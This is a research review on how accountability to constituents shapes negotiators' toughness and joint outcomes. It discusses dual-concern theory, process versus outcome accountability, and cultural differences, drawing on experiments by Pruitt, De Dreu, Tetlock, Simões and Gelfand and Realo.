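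Constituents sometimes reward a representative who ignores their demands. In *Trust*, a book on the United States Congress, Bianco (1994) explains this as a choice between rewarding her for carrying out their demands and for using her own judgement. One of his cases is the Ethics Act of 1989, through which members of Congress raised their own pay without losing office.

### Party loyalty, voters and term limits

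If representatives are tough because they fear losing votes, they should become more flexible when their voters are divided or when they cannot run for re-election. Druckman, Parlamis and Burns (2022), in *Can loyal party members be flexible negotiators?*, tested both predictions with online participants who played members of Congress negotiating a budget. They measured flexibility as the percentage by which participants moved on four spending issues.

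In the first experiment, some participants played loyal party members and others played "thoughtful" ones. Half of each group represented districts that consistently supported their party, and half represented mixed districts. Playing a loyal member made participants less flexible, especially on the issues their own side cared about most, but the type of district made no difference.

This suggests that a negotiator's idea of her role can matter more than her prospects with constituents. The patent experiment also supports this, since the lawyers followed their clients' instructions even after reading that pleasing them hardly mattered. However, the voters in the budget experiment were fictional, which made them easier to ignore than real constituents.

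All the participants in the second experiment were loyal. Only some faced term limits. Some were party whips, who keep members in line with the party, and others were bipartisan coordinators. Participants without term limits moved more on the other side's preferred issues than those with term limits, and bipartisan coordinators moved more than party whips.

Term-limited members had no re-election to protect, so fear of voters would predict that they give more ground than members who could stay, but they gave less. Perhaps the members who could stay expected to need their opponents' cooperation later, although the prospect of meeting again had not softened the students with hawkish constituents.

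Loyalty mainly affected how firmly participants held to their own most valuable issues. This kind of firmness does the least harm because it can be part of a good trade. Druckman and colleagues measured movement, so we cannot tell from the results how good the final budgets were for either side.

### Keeping the job

A representative who wants to keep her job has good reason to learn what her constituents expect and to make offers that match. Toughness helps her if they expect it but can hurt her if they don't. When she cannot ask them, toughness may seem safer, especially if she thinks they distrust her.

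Whether putting on a fight serves the constituents depends on how realistic their expectations are. A representative could try to change those expectations before the talks, and Willard found some evidence that giving constituents information about the potential outcomes can work. A union official who shows her members the employer's accounts may persuade them that 3.5 per cent is a good result, and she can then accept it without putting on a fight.

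But constituents are also more likely to hire optimists. If a rival for the post promises 5 per cent, an official who warns that asking for it will probably lead to a strike may never get to negotiate.

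## Does accountability always lower the joint outcome?

Both sides can lose points by holding out, but also by conceding too easily. In the earlier example, two negotiators divide two issues, the first worth up to 400 points to A and 100 to B, the second worth up to 100 to A and 400 to B. Together they earn the maximum of 800 points only if A is firm about the first issue and B about the second. If accountability makes negotiators firmer, it might help them reach that trade or prevent it. *Dual-concern theory* is an attempt to predict which will happen.

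### Two concerns and four strategies

The psychologists Dean Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin set out the theory in a 1986 book. It starts from two motives, how much a negotiator cares about her own side's outcome and how much she cares about the other side's. Each combination leads to a different strategy.

| | Cares little about the other side's outcome | Cares a lot about the other side's outcome |
|---|---|---|
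| **Cares a lot about her own** | *Contending*: she makes threats and sticks to a fixed position | *Problem solving*: she looks for a deal that suits both sides |
| **Cares little about her own** | *Inaction*: she does as little as possible or withdraws | *Yielding*: she gives way |

A negotiator also considers whether a strategy is likely to work and what its drawbacks would be. A union official who cares about both sides may still threaten a strike if she thinks the employer will never talk openly about the firm's finances.

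*A Test of the Dual Concern Theory and Power Differential Effect* (Shearman, 2004) traces dual concern theory to a chart that Blake and Mouton drew up in 1964 to describe managers by their concern for production and for people. Some later researchers added compromise as a fifth strategy in the middle of the chart. Pruitt and Rubin thought this unnecessary because they saw compromise as either half-hearted problem solving or yielding by both sides.

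The theory works only if the two concerns are separate, so that caring more about the employer doesn't mean caring less about one's members. Shearman cites two studies in which the correlation between the two concerns was close to zero. *Concern for the Other's Goals* (1996) also supports this. In a scenario study and a simulation with undergraduates, cooperative people behaved less aggressively than competitive ones mainly because they cared more about the other side's goals, not because they cared less about their own.

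A representative who has to justify a deal to her group tends to treat the group's interests as her own, so accountability should raise her concern for her side's outcome. This concern, which researchers call *resistance to yielding*, also rises when negotiators think about what they might lose, and falls when they think about possible gains or fear a confrontation. Dual concern theory predicts that accountability shifts a negotiator who cares about the other side from yielding to problem solving, and makes one who doesn't care more likely to contend.

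### The same pressure on two kinds of negotiator

Suppose A multiplies her own points by a weight *s* and B's points by a weight *o*, and wants the settlement with the highest total. Keeping all of issue 1 is worth 400*s* to her and letting B have it is worth 100*o*, so she keeps it if *o* is less than 4*s*. She keeps issue 2 only if 100*s* is more than 400*o*, which means *o* is less than a quarter of *s*. Between those limits, she keeps issue 1 and gives up issue 2, which is the trade. If B weights his own points and A's in the same way, the results are as follows.

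| Weight on own points (*s*) | Weight on the other's points (*o*) | What each negotiator does | Joint outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | Gives way on both issues | 500 if they end up splitting both |
| 1 | 1 | Keeps the more valuable issue and gives up the other | 800 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Is willing to make the trade | 800 if they bother to look for it |
| 1 | 0.2 | Insists on both issues | 500 if they split both, 0 if the talks fail |

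If accountability raises *s* from 0.2 to 1, the joint outcome rises by 300 points for negotiators who care about each other (first row to second) and falls by at least 300 for those who care little about each other (third row to fourth).

In the third row, the theory predicts inaction. The trade is worth only 160 to a negotiator with two low weights, against 800 to one with two high weights. If the negotiator with low weights values the effort of finding the trade at 200, she won't look for it, and accountability can't make things worse because there would be no deal anyway. But complete inaction is probably rare in the laboratory, because students have come to negotiate and have little else to do until the session ends.

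In this calculation, accountability improves the deal only for cooperative negotiators who would otherwise be too soft. A negotiator with an *o* of 1 makes the trade whenever *s* is between 0.25 and 4. If her *s* starts at 0.5, making her accountable adds nothing, because she was already firm enough. If fear of her members pushes *s* above 4, she insists on both issues even though she cares about the other side.

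A and B can also see each other's points in this example. Real negotiators have to find out what the other side values, so accountability might help or hurt them by changing how accurately they judge it.

### The two-edged sword

Ben-Yoav and Pruitt tested the prediction in *Accountability to constituents: A two-edged sword* (1984). In an integrative negotiation, they varied accountability and, separately, whether the negotiators expected to cooperate with each other afterwards. They used the expectation of cooperation to raise concern for the other side. For example, a union official and a factory manager who will have to run a new shift system together each have a reason to care whether the other can live with the contract.

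Negotiators who didn't expect to cooperate later became more contentious when they were accountable, and their joint outcomes fell. Among those who did expect to cooperate, accountability raised joint outcomes.

Druckman recorded a correlation of −.46 for this experiment, which corresponds to about 21 per cent of the variation in yielding. With groups of equal size, that is a difference of about one standard deviation between the group averages, and it would be statistically significant with as few as 20 pairs. The figure probably covers only the negotiators who expected to cooperate, since two opposite effects would largely cancel out in an average over the whole experiment.

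Druckman's explanation is that these representatives had a cooperative orientation and yielded to reach a settlement. The theory instead predicts that if accountability makes a cooperative negotiator care more about her own side, she will yield less and look harder for a trade than one who answers to nobody.

Measures of yielding can easily count problem solving as yielding. If A begins by demanding all of both issues and ends with the 800-point trade, she has abandoned issue 2 completely, which looks like a large concession, but she has given up only 100 of her 500 points. If she had split both issues, she would have moved just as far in total but given up 250 points. The joint outcome is a better guide. Two negotiators who merely give way to each other have no particular reason to end up with more points between them, so the higher joint outcomes fit problem solving better than yielding.

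In a companion paper of the same year, *Resistance to yielding and the expectation of cooperative future interaction in negotiation*, Ben-Yoav and Pruitt tested the more general idea behind the experiment. In the theory, accountability matters only because it makes people harder to move, so anything else that does this should have the same effect. Ben-Yoav and Pruitt found that negotiators who expected to cooperate later cared more about the other side's interests, did more problem solving and reached better joint outcomes if they also had reason to resist yielding. Without that reason, the expectation didn't bring the same gain. According to the theory, friendly negotiators who are easy to move accept the first tolerable offer and stop before they find the trade.

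The two papers fit together well, but they are weaker support than two independent experiments would be. They came from the same pair of researchers in the same year, and both relied on the expectation of future cooperation to make people care about the other side.

### What 28 studies add

De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon pooled a much larger body of evidence in *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (2000), a meta-analysis of 28 studies. They compared *prosocial* negotiators, who wanted both sides to do well, with *egoistic* negotiators, who cared only about their own results. An older theory by the psychologist Morton Deutsch holds that a cooperative orientation leads to constructive talks and a competitive one to destructive talks. Under dual-concern theory, a cooperative orientation should help only people who also resist yielding.

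The results supported dual-concern theory. Prosocial negotiators were less contentious, did more problem solving and reached higher joint outcomes than egoistic ones when resistance to yielding was high or unknown, but not when it was low. The studies with unknown resistance probably resemble those with high resistance, because laboratory participants usually have points or prizes to protect. If so, most participants are already fairly firm before anyone makes them accountable, and more firmness may do little for the cooperative ones, as the calculation above suggests.

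De Dreu and colleagues measured the effect of a prosocial motive at different levels of resistance. Testing whether accountability improves deals instead requires comparing high and low resistance among people with the same motive. The study's result fits two very different situations, shown here with invented joint outcomes.

| | Low resistance | High resistance |
|---|---|---|
| **Resistance helps prosocial pairs** | | |
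| Prosocial pairs | 600 | 750 |
| Egoistic pairs | 600 | 450 |
| **Resistance doesn't help anybody** | | |
| Prosocial pairs | 700 | 700 |
| Egoistic pairs | 700 | 450 |

In both cases, a prosocial motive improves the joint outcome only when resistance is high. But high resistance adds 150 points to the joint outcome of prosocial pairs in the first case and nothing in the second. The meta-analysis is good evidence that a cooperative motive protects negotiators from the harm firmness can do. It leaves open whether firmness also improves the outcomes of cooperative negotiators, as Ben-Yoav and Pruitt more surprisingly found.

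The results also varied with how researchers recruited participants and scored pairs who failed to agree, and with whether the study had been published. Crediting failed pairs with points, as in the union contract experiments, understates how much contending lowers the joint outcome.

The source of a cooperative motive seems to matter less. Both this meta-analysis and Druckman's 1994 one found that naturally cooperative people behave much like those an experimenter has made cooperative through instructions, pay or the prospect of meeting again. So it is reasonable to expect something like Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's result when the motive comes from elsewhere, such as dovish constituents.

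However, the evidence on dovish constituents is mixed. Dovish pairs in the union contract experiments had reason to care about both sides because they could also win a bonus. They deadlocked less often than hawkish pairs but showed no sign of finding better trades.

### How well does the theory predict problem solving?

The prediction that accountability can help depends on the claim, in the top right of the table of strategies, that two strong concerns lead to problem solving. In several experiments, that claim was one of the theory's weaker points.

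*A Test of the Motivations Underlying Choice of Conflict Strategies* (1999) examined what people were thinking about when they chose how to handle a conflict. The two concerns explained the choice to dominate or oblige the other side quite well, with statistical models accounting for up to 41 per cent of the variation. But the concerns didn't combine as the theory predicts to explain the choice to avoid the conflict, compromise or integrate both sides' interests.

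Shearman had 356 people role-play a negotiation with a fully integrative solution, which they could find only by exchanging information. The instructions varied how much the negotiators should care about themselves and about the other side. Coders classified the negotiators' strategies from videotapes. The results at best partially supported earlier findings on the theory, whether Shearman used the concerns assigned in the instructions or the ones participants reported.

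Only about 12 per cent of Shearman's pairs found the integrative solution, and most divided what they were arguing over, so any influence on finding trades is hard to detect. Pairs who exchanged more information were more likely to succeed, and strategies were related to outcomes as the theory predicts. But the link between people's concerns and their strategies was weak. A union official, for example, may want the best for both sides and still not think to ask whether the employer cares more about pay or about shifts.

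Negotiators' choices can also depend on how the opponent behaves. Rhoades and Carnevale (1999), in *The Behavioral Context of Strategic Choice in Negotiation*, gave undergraduates written conflicts and varied the reader's concern for each side and what the other party did. The theory predicted the students' choices when the opponent behaved as the students' own motives would have led them to behave. In most other conditions, matching the opponent's behaviour explained their choices better. Rhoades and Carnevale concluded that combining motives and matching might give the best predictions.

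If people match their opponents, accountability would raise the joint outcome mainly when both sides are cooperative. A representative who wants to solve problems but faces someone making threats may start making threats herself. In the mixed union and management pairs, the representatives of dovish groups seem to have been slower to retaliate, since they got the worse deal. Whether or not she retaliates, a representative can't count on the trade if the other side doesn't return her concern.

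### Does expecting to meet again soften representatives?

Other experiments give some reason to doubt that expecting future dealings is enough to make representatives cooperative. In the union contract experiments, telling students that they would face the same opponent again had no effect on their results, though in the patent scenario, mentioning future business lowered the lawyers' demands.

These experiments are not failed replications of the two-edged sword effect. Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's negotiators expected to cooperate in future, while the students in the contract experiments expected only to negotiate again. The contract experiments also didn't vary accountability, so they couldn't show whether it has opposite effects on cooperative and uncooperative people. The patent experiment did vary it, but the negotiators had only a licence fee to settle, so there were no trade-offs between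 issues for accountability to help them find.

The later experiments weaken the practical advice one might draw from the 1984 papers. A company that wants its negotiator to be both firm and constructive can't rely on reminding her that she will meet the same people next year. It would probably do better to give the two sides some work to do together and tell her that it wants the other side to be content with the deal.

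Making the two negotiators answer to each other might also help. Bouwman, van Thiel and colleagues (2018) cite research by Roderick Kramer and others in which negotiators who felt accountable to one another cared more about equal outcomes. Accountability to the other negotiator plausibly raises concern for the other side, whereas accountability to constituents raises concern for one's own. But wanting equal outcomes can lead negotiators to split every issue evenly and miss the trade between issues that would improve the joint outcome.

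Later researchers have often cited only the experiment's competitive finding. In the same article, Bouwman and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that negotiators are more "contentious" when they expect to answer for the result. This is correct for negotiators who have no reason to cooperate, and they may well be more common. But such citations omit that accountability also had the opposite effect in the experiment.

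### How much to rely on the reversal

There is fairly strong evidence that accountability does less harm to the joint outcome when negotiators also care about the other side. The two 1984 papers and the 28 pooled studies all support this, and several kinds of cooperative motive seem to reduce the harm.

The evidence that accountability can lead cooperative negotiators to better deals is much weaker. It comes mainly from the two-edged sword experiment, and a first experiment with a striking result often overestimates the effect. An experimenter would need about 15 pairs in each of two conditions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as −.46, but about 64 pairs in each if the true effect is about half that size. Many of the early bargaining experiments were smaller than that, so a failure to find a benefit among cooperative negotiators would be weak evidence that there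 is none.

The benefit also probably arises in fewer situations than "two-edged sword" suggests. It requires issues that the two sides value differently, negotiators who would otherwise give in too soon, and an opponent who responds in kind. A union official who already bargains hard and gets on well with the employer meets only some of these conditions. Making her answer to a members' meeting could leave her deal unchanged or push her to insist on the shift system as well as the raise.

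## Does it matter whether the negotiator answers for the process or the result?

In most of the experiments so far, representatives expected constituents to judge the deal they brought back. Constituents could also ask how a representative negotiated, for example whether she found out what the other side cared about before making an offer. Psychologists who study judgment have found that having to explain their reasoning can make people think more carefully, which might help a negotiator find a trade. But it has this effect only under certain conditions, which representatives who answer to constituents seldom meet.

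### When accountability makes people think

The psychologist Philip Tetlock set out the main conditions in a 1985 essay. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, which summarizes it, Tetlock assumed that people want the approval of those they answer to and prefer to get it with little effort. If they know their audience's views, the easiest course is to adopt them. If they don't, and haven't yet made up their minds, they have to examine the evidence to prepare for objections from any direction. In a study in which people judged a murder case, accountability improved how they weighed the evidence only if they knew about it before seeing the evidence.

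In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested these ideas by asking 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including capital punishment. Some believed that their answers were anonymous. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded discussion. Some of this second group knew that the other person was liberal or conservative, and the rest knew nothing about the person. Participants also wrote down their thoughts, either before or after stating an opinion, and the researchers scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. For example, someone who only called capital punishment barbaric scored 1, while someone who thought that certain crimes deserved death but worried about executing the innocent scored 3.

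The results supported all three predictions. People who knew their audience's views shifted their own towards them. Those who didn't know the audience's views thought in more complex ways if they hadn't yet committed themselves to a position. People who had already stated an opinion spent most of their effort defending it.

A union official is often in the wrong position on both counts. She knows or assumes that her members want toughness, and if she has promised them 5 per cent, she has an opinion to defend before she hears the employer. Tetlock and colleagues similarly explain the competitive behaviour of accountable negotiators as an effort to look strong to constituents who favour a tough stand. They also cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers put the most resources into a failing policy when they had little job security and answered to a sceptical board.

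Under Tetlock's conditions, representatives should think harder when they don't know their constituents' views. This seems to conflict with Benton and Druckman's finding that representatives bargain competitively when their constituents are silent. But silence may not leave those views unknown in Tetlock's sense. A representative can guess that her own side would like to win, whereas someone about to meet a stranger can't tell whether he is liberal or conservative.

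The research review *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) adds that the audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and have a legitimate reason to ask. Few audiences have all these qualities. In *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), Tetlock says that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

Even the right kind of audience can make people think more without improving their judgment. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked students to predict someone's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Some students also read irrelevant details, such as how often he played tennis. These details pulled predictions towards the average, especially among students who had to justify their predictions. Those students used more of the information but were no better at telling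 which of it mattered. A union official preparing to explain herself could likewise read too much into an employer's passing remark.

### Judging the method instead of the result

In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared people held accountable for how they made judgments with people held accountable for how accurate the judgments were. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) report in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that the first group's probability judgments were better calibrated. A person is well calibrated if, for instance, the things she calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time.

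Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that people who answer for their method feel safe as long as they can defend it, while those who answer for the result become too anxious to think flexibly. Rewarding the result also gives people less reason to improve their method, because the result depends partly on luck. Simonson and Staw found in 1992 that answering for the result made people more likely to stick with a failing course of action. A union leader whose members judge only the final contract might prolong a hopeless strike for the same reason.

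Patil and colleagues doubt that the groups in these experiments differed only in the kind of accountability. People who answered for the result usually knew the standard, such as the prediction of a statistical model in Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's work. People who answered for their method usually didn't know which methods their evaluators preferred, and Tetlock had found that not knowing an audience's views makes people think. They also expected an interview about their reasoning, while many people in the other groups could only earn a bonus. The interview may have made them feel that somebody valued their views.

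In an organisation with a rulebook, people know which methods their evaluators approve of. Patil and colleagues expect many of them to follow the rules to protect themselves, even when the rules are bad.

The advantage of process accountability also seems to depend on the task. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability consistently improved judgments in fairly simple tasks but had no such advantage in *configural* ones, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Patil and colleagues report that outcome accountability did better in the configural tasks.

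### Negotiators who answer to an expert

In *Unfixing the fixed-pie*, De Dreu, Koole and Steinel (2000) tested process accountability by holding some negotiators accountable for how they negotiated. In the first experiment, which was face-to-face, these negotiators were less prone to the fixed-pie perception and reached more integrative agreements. In the second, accountable negotiators revised that perception even though the experimenters held the exchange of information constant. Accountability therefore changed how negotiators interpreted the information they had, apart from any effect on how much they asked for.

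These negotiators expected an interview with a negotiation expert and didn't have to please constituents. Patil and colleagues list the study among those in which participants didn't know what their evaluators regarded as good procedure. A negotiator can't impress such an evaluator simply by looking tough, and an expert is more likely than a constituent to recognise a good trade.

De Dreu, Koole and Steinel's explanation is that accountability makes negotiators want to understand the situation accurately, a wish researchers call *epistemic motivation*. It differs from both motives in dual-concern theory, because a negotiator can care a great deal about both sides and still misjudge what the other side wants.

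In three experiments, De Dreu, Beersma and colleagues (*Motivated Information Processing, Strategic Choice, and the Quality of Negotiated Agreement*, 2006) raised negotiators' epistemic motivation by making them accountable for the process, and varied whether the negotiators cared about both sides or only their own. Negotiators with high epistemic motivation and a cooperative motive remembered more cooperative than competitive tactics, trusted each other more and reached higher joint outcomes.

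In the third experiment, negotiators with high epistemic motivation solved more problems and earned more when the other side used cooperative tactics than when it used competitive ones. Those with low epistemic motivation made more concessions but reached low joint outcomes.

On this evidence, making a selfish negotiator answer for her process may do little good, because she will think hard about how to win. However, other studies from the early 2000s found that process accountability raised the joint outcome whether or not negotiators had a cooperative motive. Its benefit is therefore better established for cooperative negotiators than for negotiators in general.

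Process accountability may also matter more when negotiators have more issues to settle. In *The more (complex), the better* (2010), negotiators bargained over either 6 or 18 issues. Those accountable for their process created more value with 18 issues, but not with 6.

This is consistent with De Langhe and colleagues' findings. In the usual laboratory exercise, each issue has its own points and a negotiator adds them up, so having 18 issues only makes the sum longer. In a real contract, a shorter shift may be worth having only if pay stays the same, which makes the task configural. The laboratory results may therefore overstate how much process accountability would help with such contracts.

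### Process and result in one experiment

Few researchers have directly compared process and outcome accountability in negotiations. Chang, Cheng and Trotman (2013), in *The effect of outcome and process accountability on customer-supplier negotiations*, examined the question in negotiations between firms. Simões (2011), in *Outcome and process accountability in negotiation*, varied the two separately among 88 professionals in Portugal who regularly negotiate.

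The participants worked in pairs, one playing an employer and the other a candidate the employer had already chosen. They had up to 20 minutes to settle five terms of the job. Simões asked all of them to cooperate and told them they would work together the next day. Some learned that a group of experts would examine their strategies and decisions, some that the experts would examine the quality of the agreement, and some that the experts would examine both. These participants also expected an interview with an expert the next day and received a sheet for notes on whatever the experts would judge.

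| What the experts would judge | Average joint outcome | Gain over no judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 916 | |
| The agreement | 968 | 52 |
| The way of negotiating | 1,150 | 234 |
| Both | 1,326 | 410 |

Pairs who answered for both the process and the result earned 45 per cent more than pairs who answered for neither. On Druckman's scale, process accountability had an effect of about .73. Outcome accountability had an effect of about .33, assuming that the article's F of 49.8 is a misprint for 4.98, as the reported probability of 3 per cent implies.

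An effect of .73 is much larger than almost anything in Druckman's meta-analysis, and there are reasons to expect a smaller one in practice. Each condition had only about 11 pairs, and Simões excluded three other pairs that turned out to be less cooperative than the rest. The note sheet may also have helped by prompting people to plan their approach.

Simões concludes that the two kinds of accountability strengthen each other, and reports an F of 5.37. But if the four groups were the same size, the averages and standard deviations in the article give an F of about 2.8, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in ten. A safer conclusion is that answering for both was better than answering for the process alone, a significant difference of 176 points.

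After the talks, participants estimated how many points each settlement had been worth to the other side. On a scale from 0 for completely wrong to 1 for exactly right, those who answered for the process averaged .64 and the others .39. Answering for the result made no difference. When Simões controlled for accuracy, process accountability no longer had a significant effect on the joint outcome. This fits the idea that negotiators found better trades because they understood each other better. But a pair that found a good trade by chance would also have learned something about each other's priorities, so the better deals may have caused some of the accuracy.

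Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's experiment gives reason to expect that answering for the result alone would also help these cooperative negotiators. Simões found a gain of 52 points, which wasn't significant, but with so few pairs he could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Simões attributes the contrast to who judged the negotiators. Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's accountable negotiators acted for a company, and their points became real money. The company's owner assessed them in writing and decided how to share the money. The Portuguese experts had no such power, and the participants didn't know what they wanted. Simões suspects that participants took the request to cooperate as a hint that the experts wanted equal shares. Pairs who answered for the result did divide their points more evenly, with the better-off side getting about 510 of every 1,000 points, compared with about 558 in the other pairs.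 However, Simões elsewhere describes the unaccountable pairs as the more equal ones.

### Could constituents judge the process?

These findings seem to favor judging a representative on how she negotiates instead of what she gets, but the benefit may depend on how precise the standards are. In a coalition game run by Bouwman, van Deemen and colleagues, viewers gave red cards mainly for low scores. The researchers propose that viewers may need more precise standards for the process, especially if the aim is to include every player, but they didn't test this. If Patil and colleagues are right, precise standards could remove the benefit, because a player who knows exactly which conduct will earn a green card can display it without real effort.

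The experiments by De Dreu and colleagues and by Simões differ from most studies of constituents in three ways: the evaluators were experts, the negotiators didn't know the evaluators' views, and the evaluators judged the process. Simões's experts judged the process in some conditions and the result in others, so we know that what they judged made a difference. But we can't tell from that comparison whether process accountability would still help if the evaluators were union members known to want a fight.

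There is some reason to doubt that it matters. The constituents in Organ's study influenced their negotiator mainly by recommending an approach, and constituents who judge the process may well reward the conduct they recommended. Hawkish constituents might favor a process in which the negotiator argues forcefully and never makes the first concession.

Constituents also need to know what happened in the talks before they can judge it. Sitting in has the drawbacks of surveillance, and otherwise they rely on the representative's account. An expert who interviews her also relies on her account, but he is better able to notice that she never asked the employer which issue mattered most.

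Patil and colleagues describe a study in which people who distrusted those they oversaw preferred to judge them on results, because they thought a good process was too easy to fake. Constituents who distrust their representative are therefore likely to judge her by the contract alone, and distrusted representatives already tend to bargain harder.

Judging negotiators on both process and result produced the best deals in Portugal. But Patil and colleagues warn that such mixtures often go wrong outside the laboratory because people concentrate on one demand and neglect the other. A representative will probably concentrate on whichever judgement could get her dismissed.

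A union could ask an experienced outside negotiator to question its official about how she explored the employer's priorities, while the members still vote on the contract. The official could not win the outside negotiator's approval just by looking tough. But if the members can vote her out and the outside negotiator can only ask questions, she has more reason to please the members.

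## Does the effect differ between cultures?

Almost all participants in the experiments so far were American, western European or Australian. Gelfand and Realo objected in 1999 that researchers had treated such findings as true of people in general, although Westerners make up only about 27 per cent of humanity. They asked how accountability would affect negotiators raised to expect people to accommodate one another.

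### Accountability as a way to enforce norms

Gelfand and Realo's argument starts from Tetlock's view that accountability enforces norms, the standards of conduct that members of a group expect of each other. A representative who wants her constituents' approval but has no instructions from them does what people around her normally approve of. American representatives usually guess that their constituents want competition, and Gelfand and Realo thought this guess reflected American norms. A representative from a place where people prize harmony would guess differently, so accountability would make her more accommodating.

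Gelfand and Realo described the difference in terms of *individualism* and *collectivism*. In individualist cultures, people see themselves as separate from their groups and try to stand out, often by competing. In collectivist cultures, people define themselves through their relationships, and norms favour harmony, especially with members of the same group. People within one country also differ in how individualist or collectivist they are. Gelfand and Realo predicted that accountability would make individualists compete more and earn less, and make collectivists cooperate more and earn more.

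Gelfand, Lim and Raver (2004), in *Culture and accountability in organizations*, later argued that every society holds people accountable but that societies differ in who answers to whom, for how many things and how strictly. One employee may feel answerable directly to her firm, while another feels answerable only to her work group, which answers to the firm. The paper does not test this theory, but the theory gives a reason for caution about experiments that use the same instructions in two countries. Participants in one country may take a fellow student who plays the "manager" seriously as a judge, while those in the other may not.

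### Asian American and Caucasian pairs

In the first test, the advertising exercise, some students had to justify their agreement to a manager and others negotiated in confidence. Of the 51 pairs, 33 were Caucasian and 18 were Asian American, and the two negotiators in each pair shared an ethnic background and a gender. The best agreement was worth 6,200 points to each side.

Gelfand and Realo recruited both Asian American and Caucasian students to get a wide range of collectivism. To measure it, they had students rate their agreement with 16 statements, such as "I hate to disagree with others in my group", from 1 to 9. Asian American pairs averaged 7.0 and Caucasian pairs 6.4. By Druckman's formula, this difference is an r of about .43, so ethnicity accounted for only about 19 per cent of the variation in collectivism. They therefore used each pair's collectivism score in their analysis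 instead of its ethnicity.

Among the accountable pairs, the more collectivist were more willing before the talks to make concessions, reported more cooperative behaviour afterwards and earned more points. In the confidential condition, the less collectivist pairs scored higher on all three measures. Each interaction between collectivism and accountability was significant at the 5 per cent level. Negotiators' impressions of their opponents followed the same pattern but fell just short of significance.

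With 51 pairs, an interaction has to account for about 8 per cent of the variation not explained by the other factors to reach significance. If the true effect is only that large, an exact repetition of the experiment would give a significant result about half the time.

The averages across all the pairs look much like earlier American results. Accountable negotiators each earned roughly 195 fewer points, about 3 per cent of the average (r = −.26), though this difference was not quite significant (p ≈ .07). Collectivism on its own was barely related to points (r = −.11). An experimenter who had not measured collectivism would have concluded, as others had, that accountability lowers outcomes slightly.

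The norm argument explains the results for the accountable pairs well but is hard to reconcile with those for the confidential pairs. If accountability pulls a union official towards whatever she thinks her members approve of, the pull should disappear when nobody judges her. Officials from collectivist and individualist backgrounds should then bargain in much the same way, and the difference between them should not reverse. The students in the confidential condition also still felt partly answerable, so one would expect a weaker version of the pattern seen in the accountable pairs.

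Gelfand and Realo suggest that everyone has both a competitive and a cooperative side, and that people are free to act on the side their culture discourages when nobody will judge them. They cite an experiment by Yamagishi (1988) in which Japanese participants competed when nobody was monitoring them. But Gelfand and Realo had not predicted the reversal, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

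Dual-concern theory offers another explanation for the points, but not for the students' intentions. Some questionnaire statements, such as "I really like to cooperate with others", would suit a measure of concern for other people in general. If the collectivist students simply cared more about the other side, accountability would have stopped them giving way too soon, as it seems to have done for Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's cooperative negotiators. Without it, they would have settled before they found the trade, which would explain why they earned fewer points in the confidential condition. But they should then also have been more willing to concede in that condition, and they were less willing.

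Two other details weaken the case. If accountable collectivists earned more because they cooperated more, pairs that reported more cooperation should have earned more, but the correlation between the two across all pairs was only .07. The accountable condition also happened to have a larger share of male pairs (15 of 23) than the confidential condition (12 of 28). Men and women seem to have reacted differently to being watched in the experiment by Pruitt and colleagues, so gender may have affected the comparison.

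### Estonian and American readers

In their second study, Gelfand and Realo gave 66 American and 43 Estonian students a written scenario about the same advertising deal and asked them to imagine representing a shop that sold paintings. Half read that they would have to justify the deal to a manager whose evaluation would help determine their salary. The others read that after many years with the shop they had complete authority and would face no evaluation. The students rated how smooth or frustrating, cooperative or competitive, and calm or violent they expected the talks to be, but did not negotiate.

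The interaction between accountability and collectivism appeared again (p < .05). Compared with less collectivist students, the more collectivist ones expected a more cooperative negotiation when they were accountable and a less cooperative one when they were not.

Gelfand and Realo chose Estonia because earlier research had found Estonians to be more collectivist than Americans, but the students in their study showed no such difference (p > .30). They attribute this to rapid change in Estonia. The study therefore did not compare two cultures as planned, and its result concerns differences between individual students, whichever country they came from.

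The instructions also varied both authority and accountability. The students who faced no evaluation had complete authority to decide, and Roloff and Campion had found that authority alone makes agreement easier. Still, the second study shows that the pattern in the first was not limited to 51 pairs at one university, at least for what people expect from a negotiation.

### Do people act on what they think their side wants?

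Gelfand and Realo did not ask students what they thought their managers wanted, so the norm remained a guess. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015) did ask, in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*. In their study, 236 women at the University of Southampton played a single round of a prisoner's dilemma for money. Each talked to her opponent by video link for a minute and then chose to cooperate or compete.

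Some of the women played as individuals. Others belonged to a group of three that would share its earnings, and each faced a member of a rival group. Half of the women expected to meet the two others on their side of the laboratory afterwards to discuss their decisions, and the rest expected to leave separately with their choices kept anonymous.

| | Chose to compete | Thought the others on their side wanted them to compete |
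|---|---|---|
| Individuals, anonymous | 17% | 22% |
| Individuals, accountable | 14% | 14% |
| Group members, anonymous | 26% | 50% |
| Group members, accountable | 50% | 55% |

About half of the group members thought their teammates wanted them to compete, whether or not they would meet those teammates later. Only the accountable members, who would meet them, competed at a similar rate. Accountability nearly doubled competition between groups (p = .011), an effect of about .22 on Druckman's scale, but had no noticeable effect on competition between individuals (p = .745). This is what we would expect if accountability enforces a norm people already know. However, the women reported what their teammates wanted only after choosing, so some may have been justifying their own choices.

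The participants were all British students, so the experiment tests Gelfand and Realo's claim that accountability makes people do what their side approves of, but not their claim that what a side approves of differs between cultures. Wildschut and colleagues also cite research in which groups competed more than individuals in Japan, a country that researchers usually class as collectivist. A collectivist norm of harmony may not apply to rival groups.

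### Who is on the other side of the table?

The negotiators Gelfand and Realo studied all dealt with someone of their own ethnicity or nationality. The researchers predicted that accountable collectivists would turn competitive towards outsiders, and that the distinction between insiders and outsiders would matter less among individualists.

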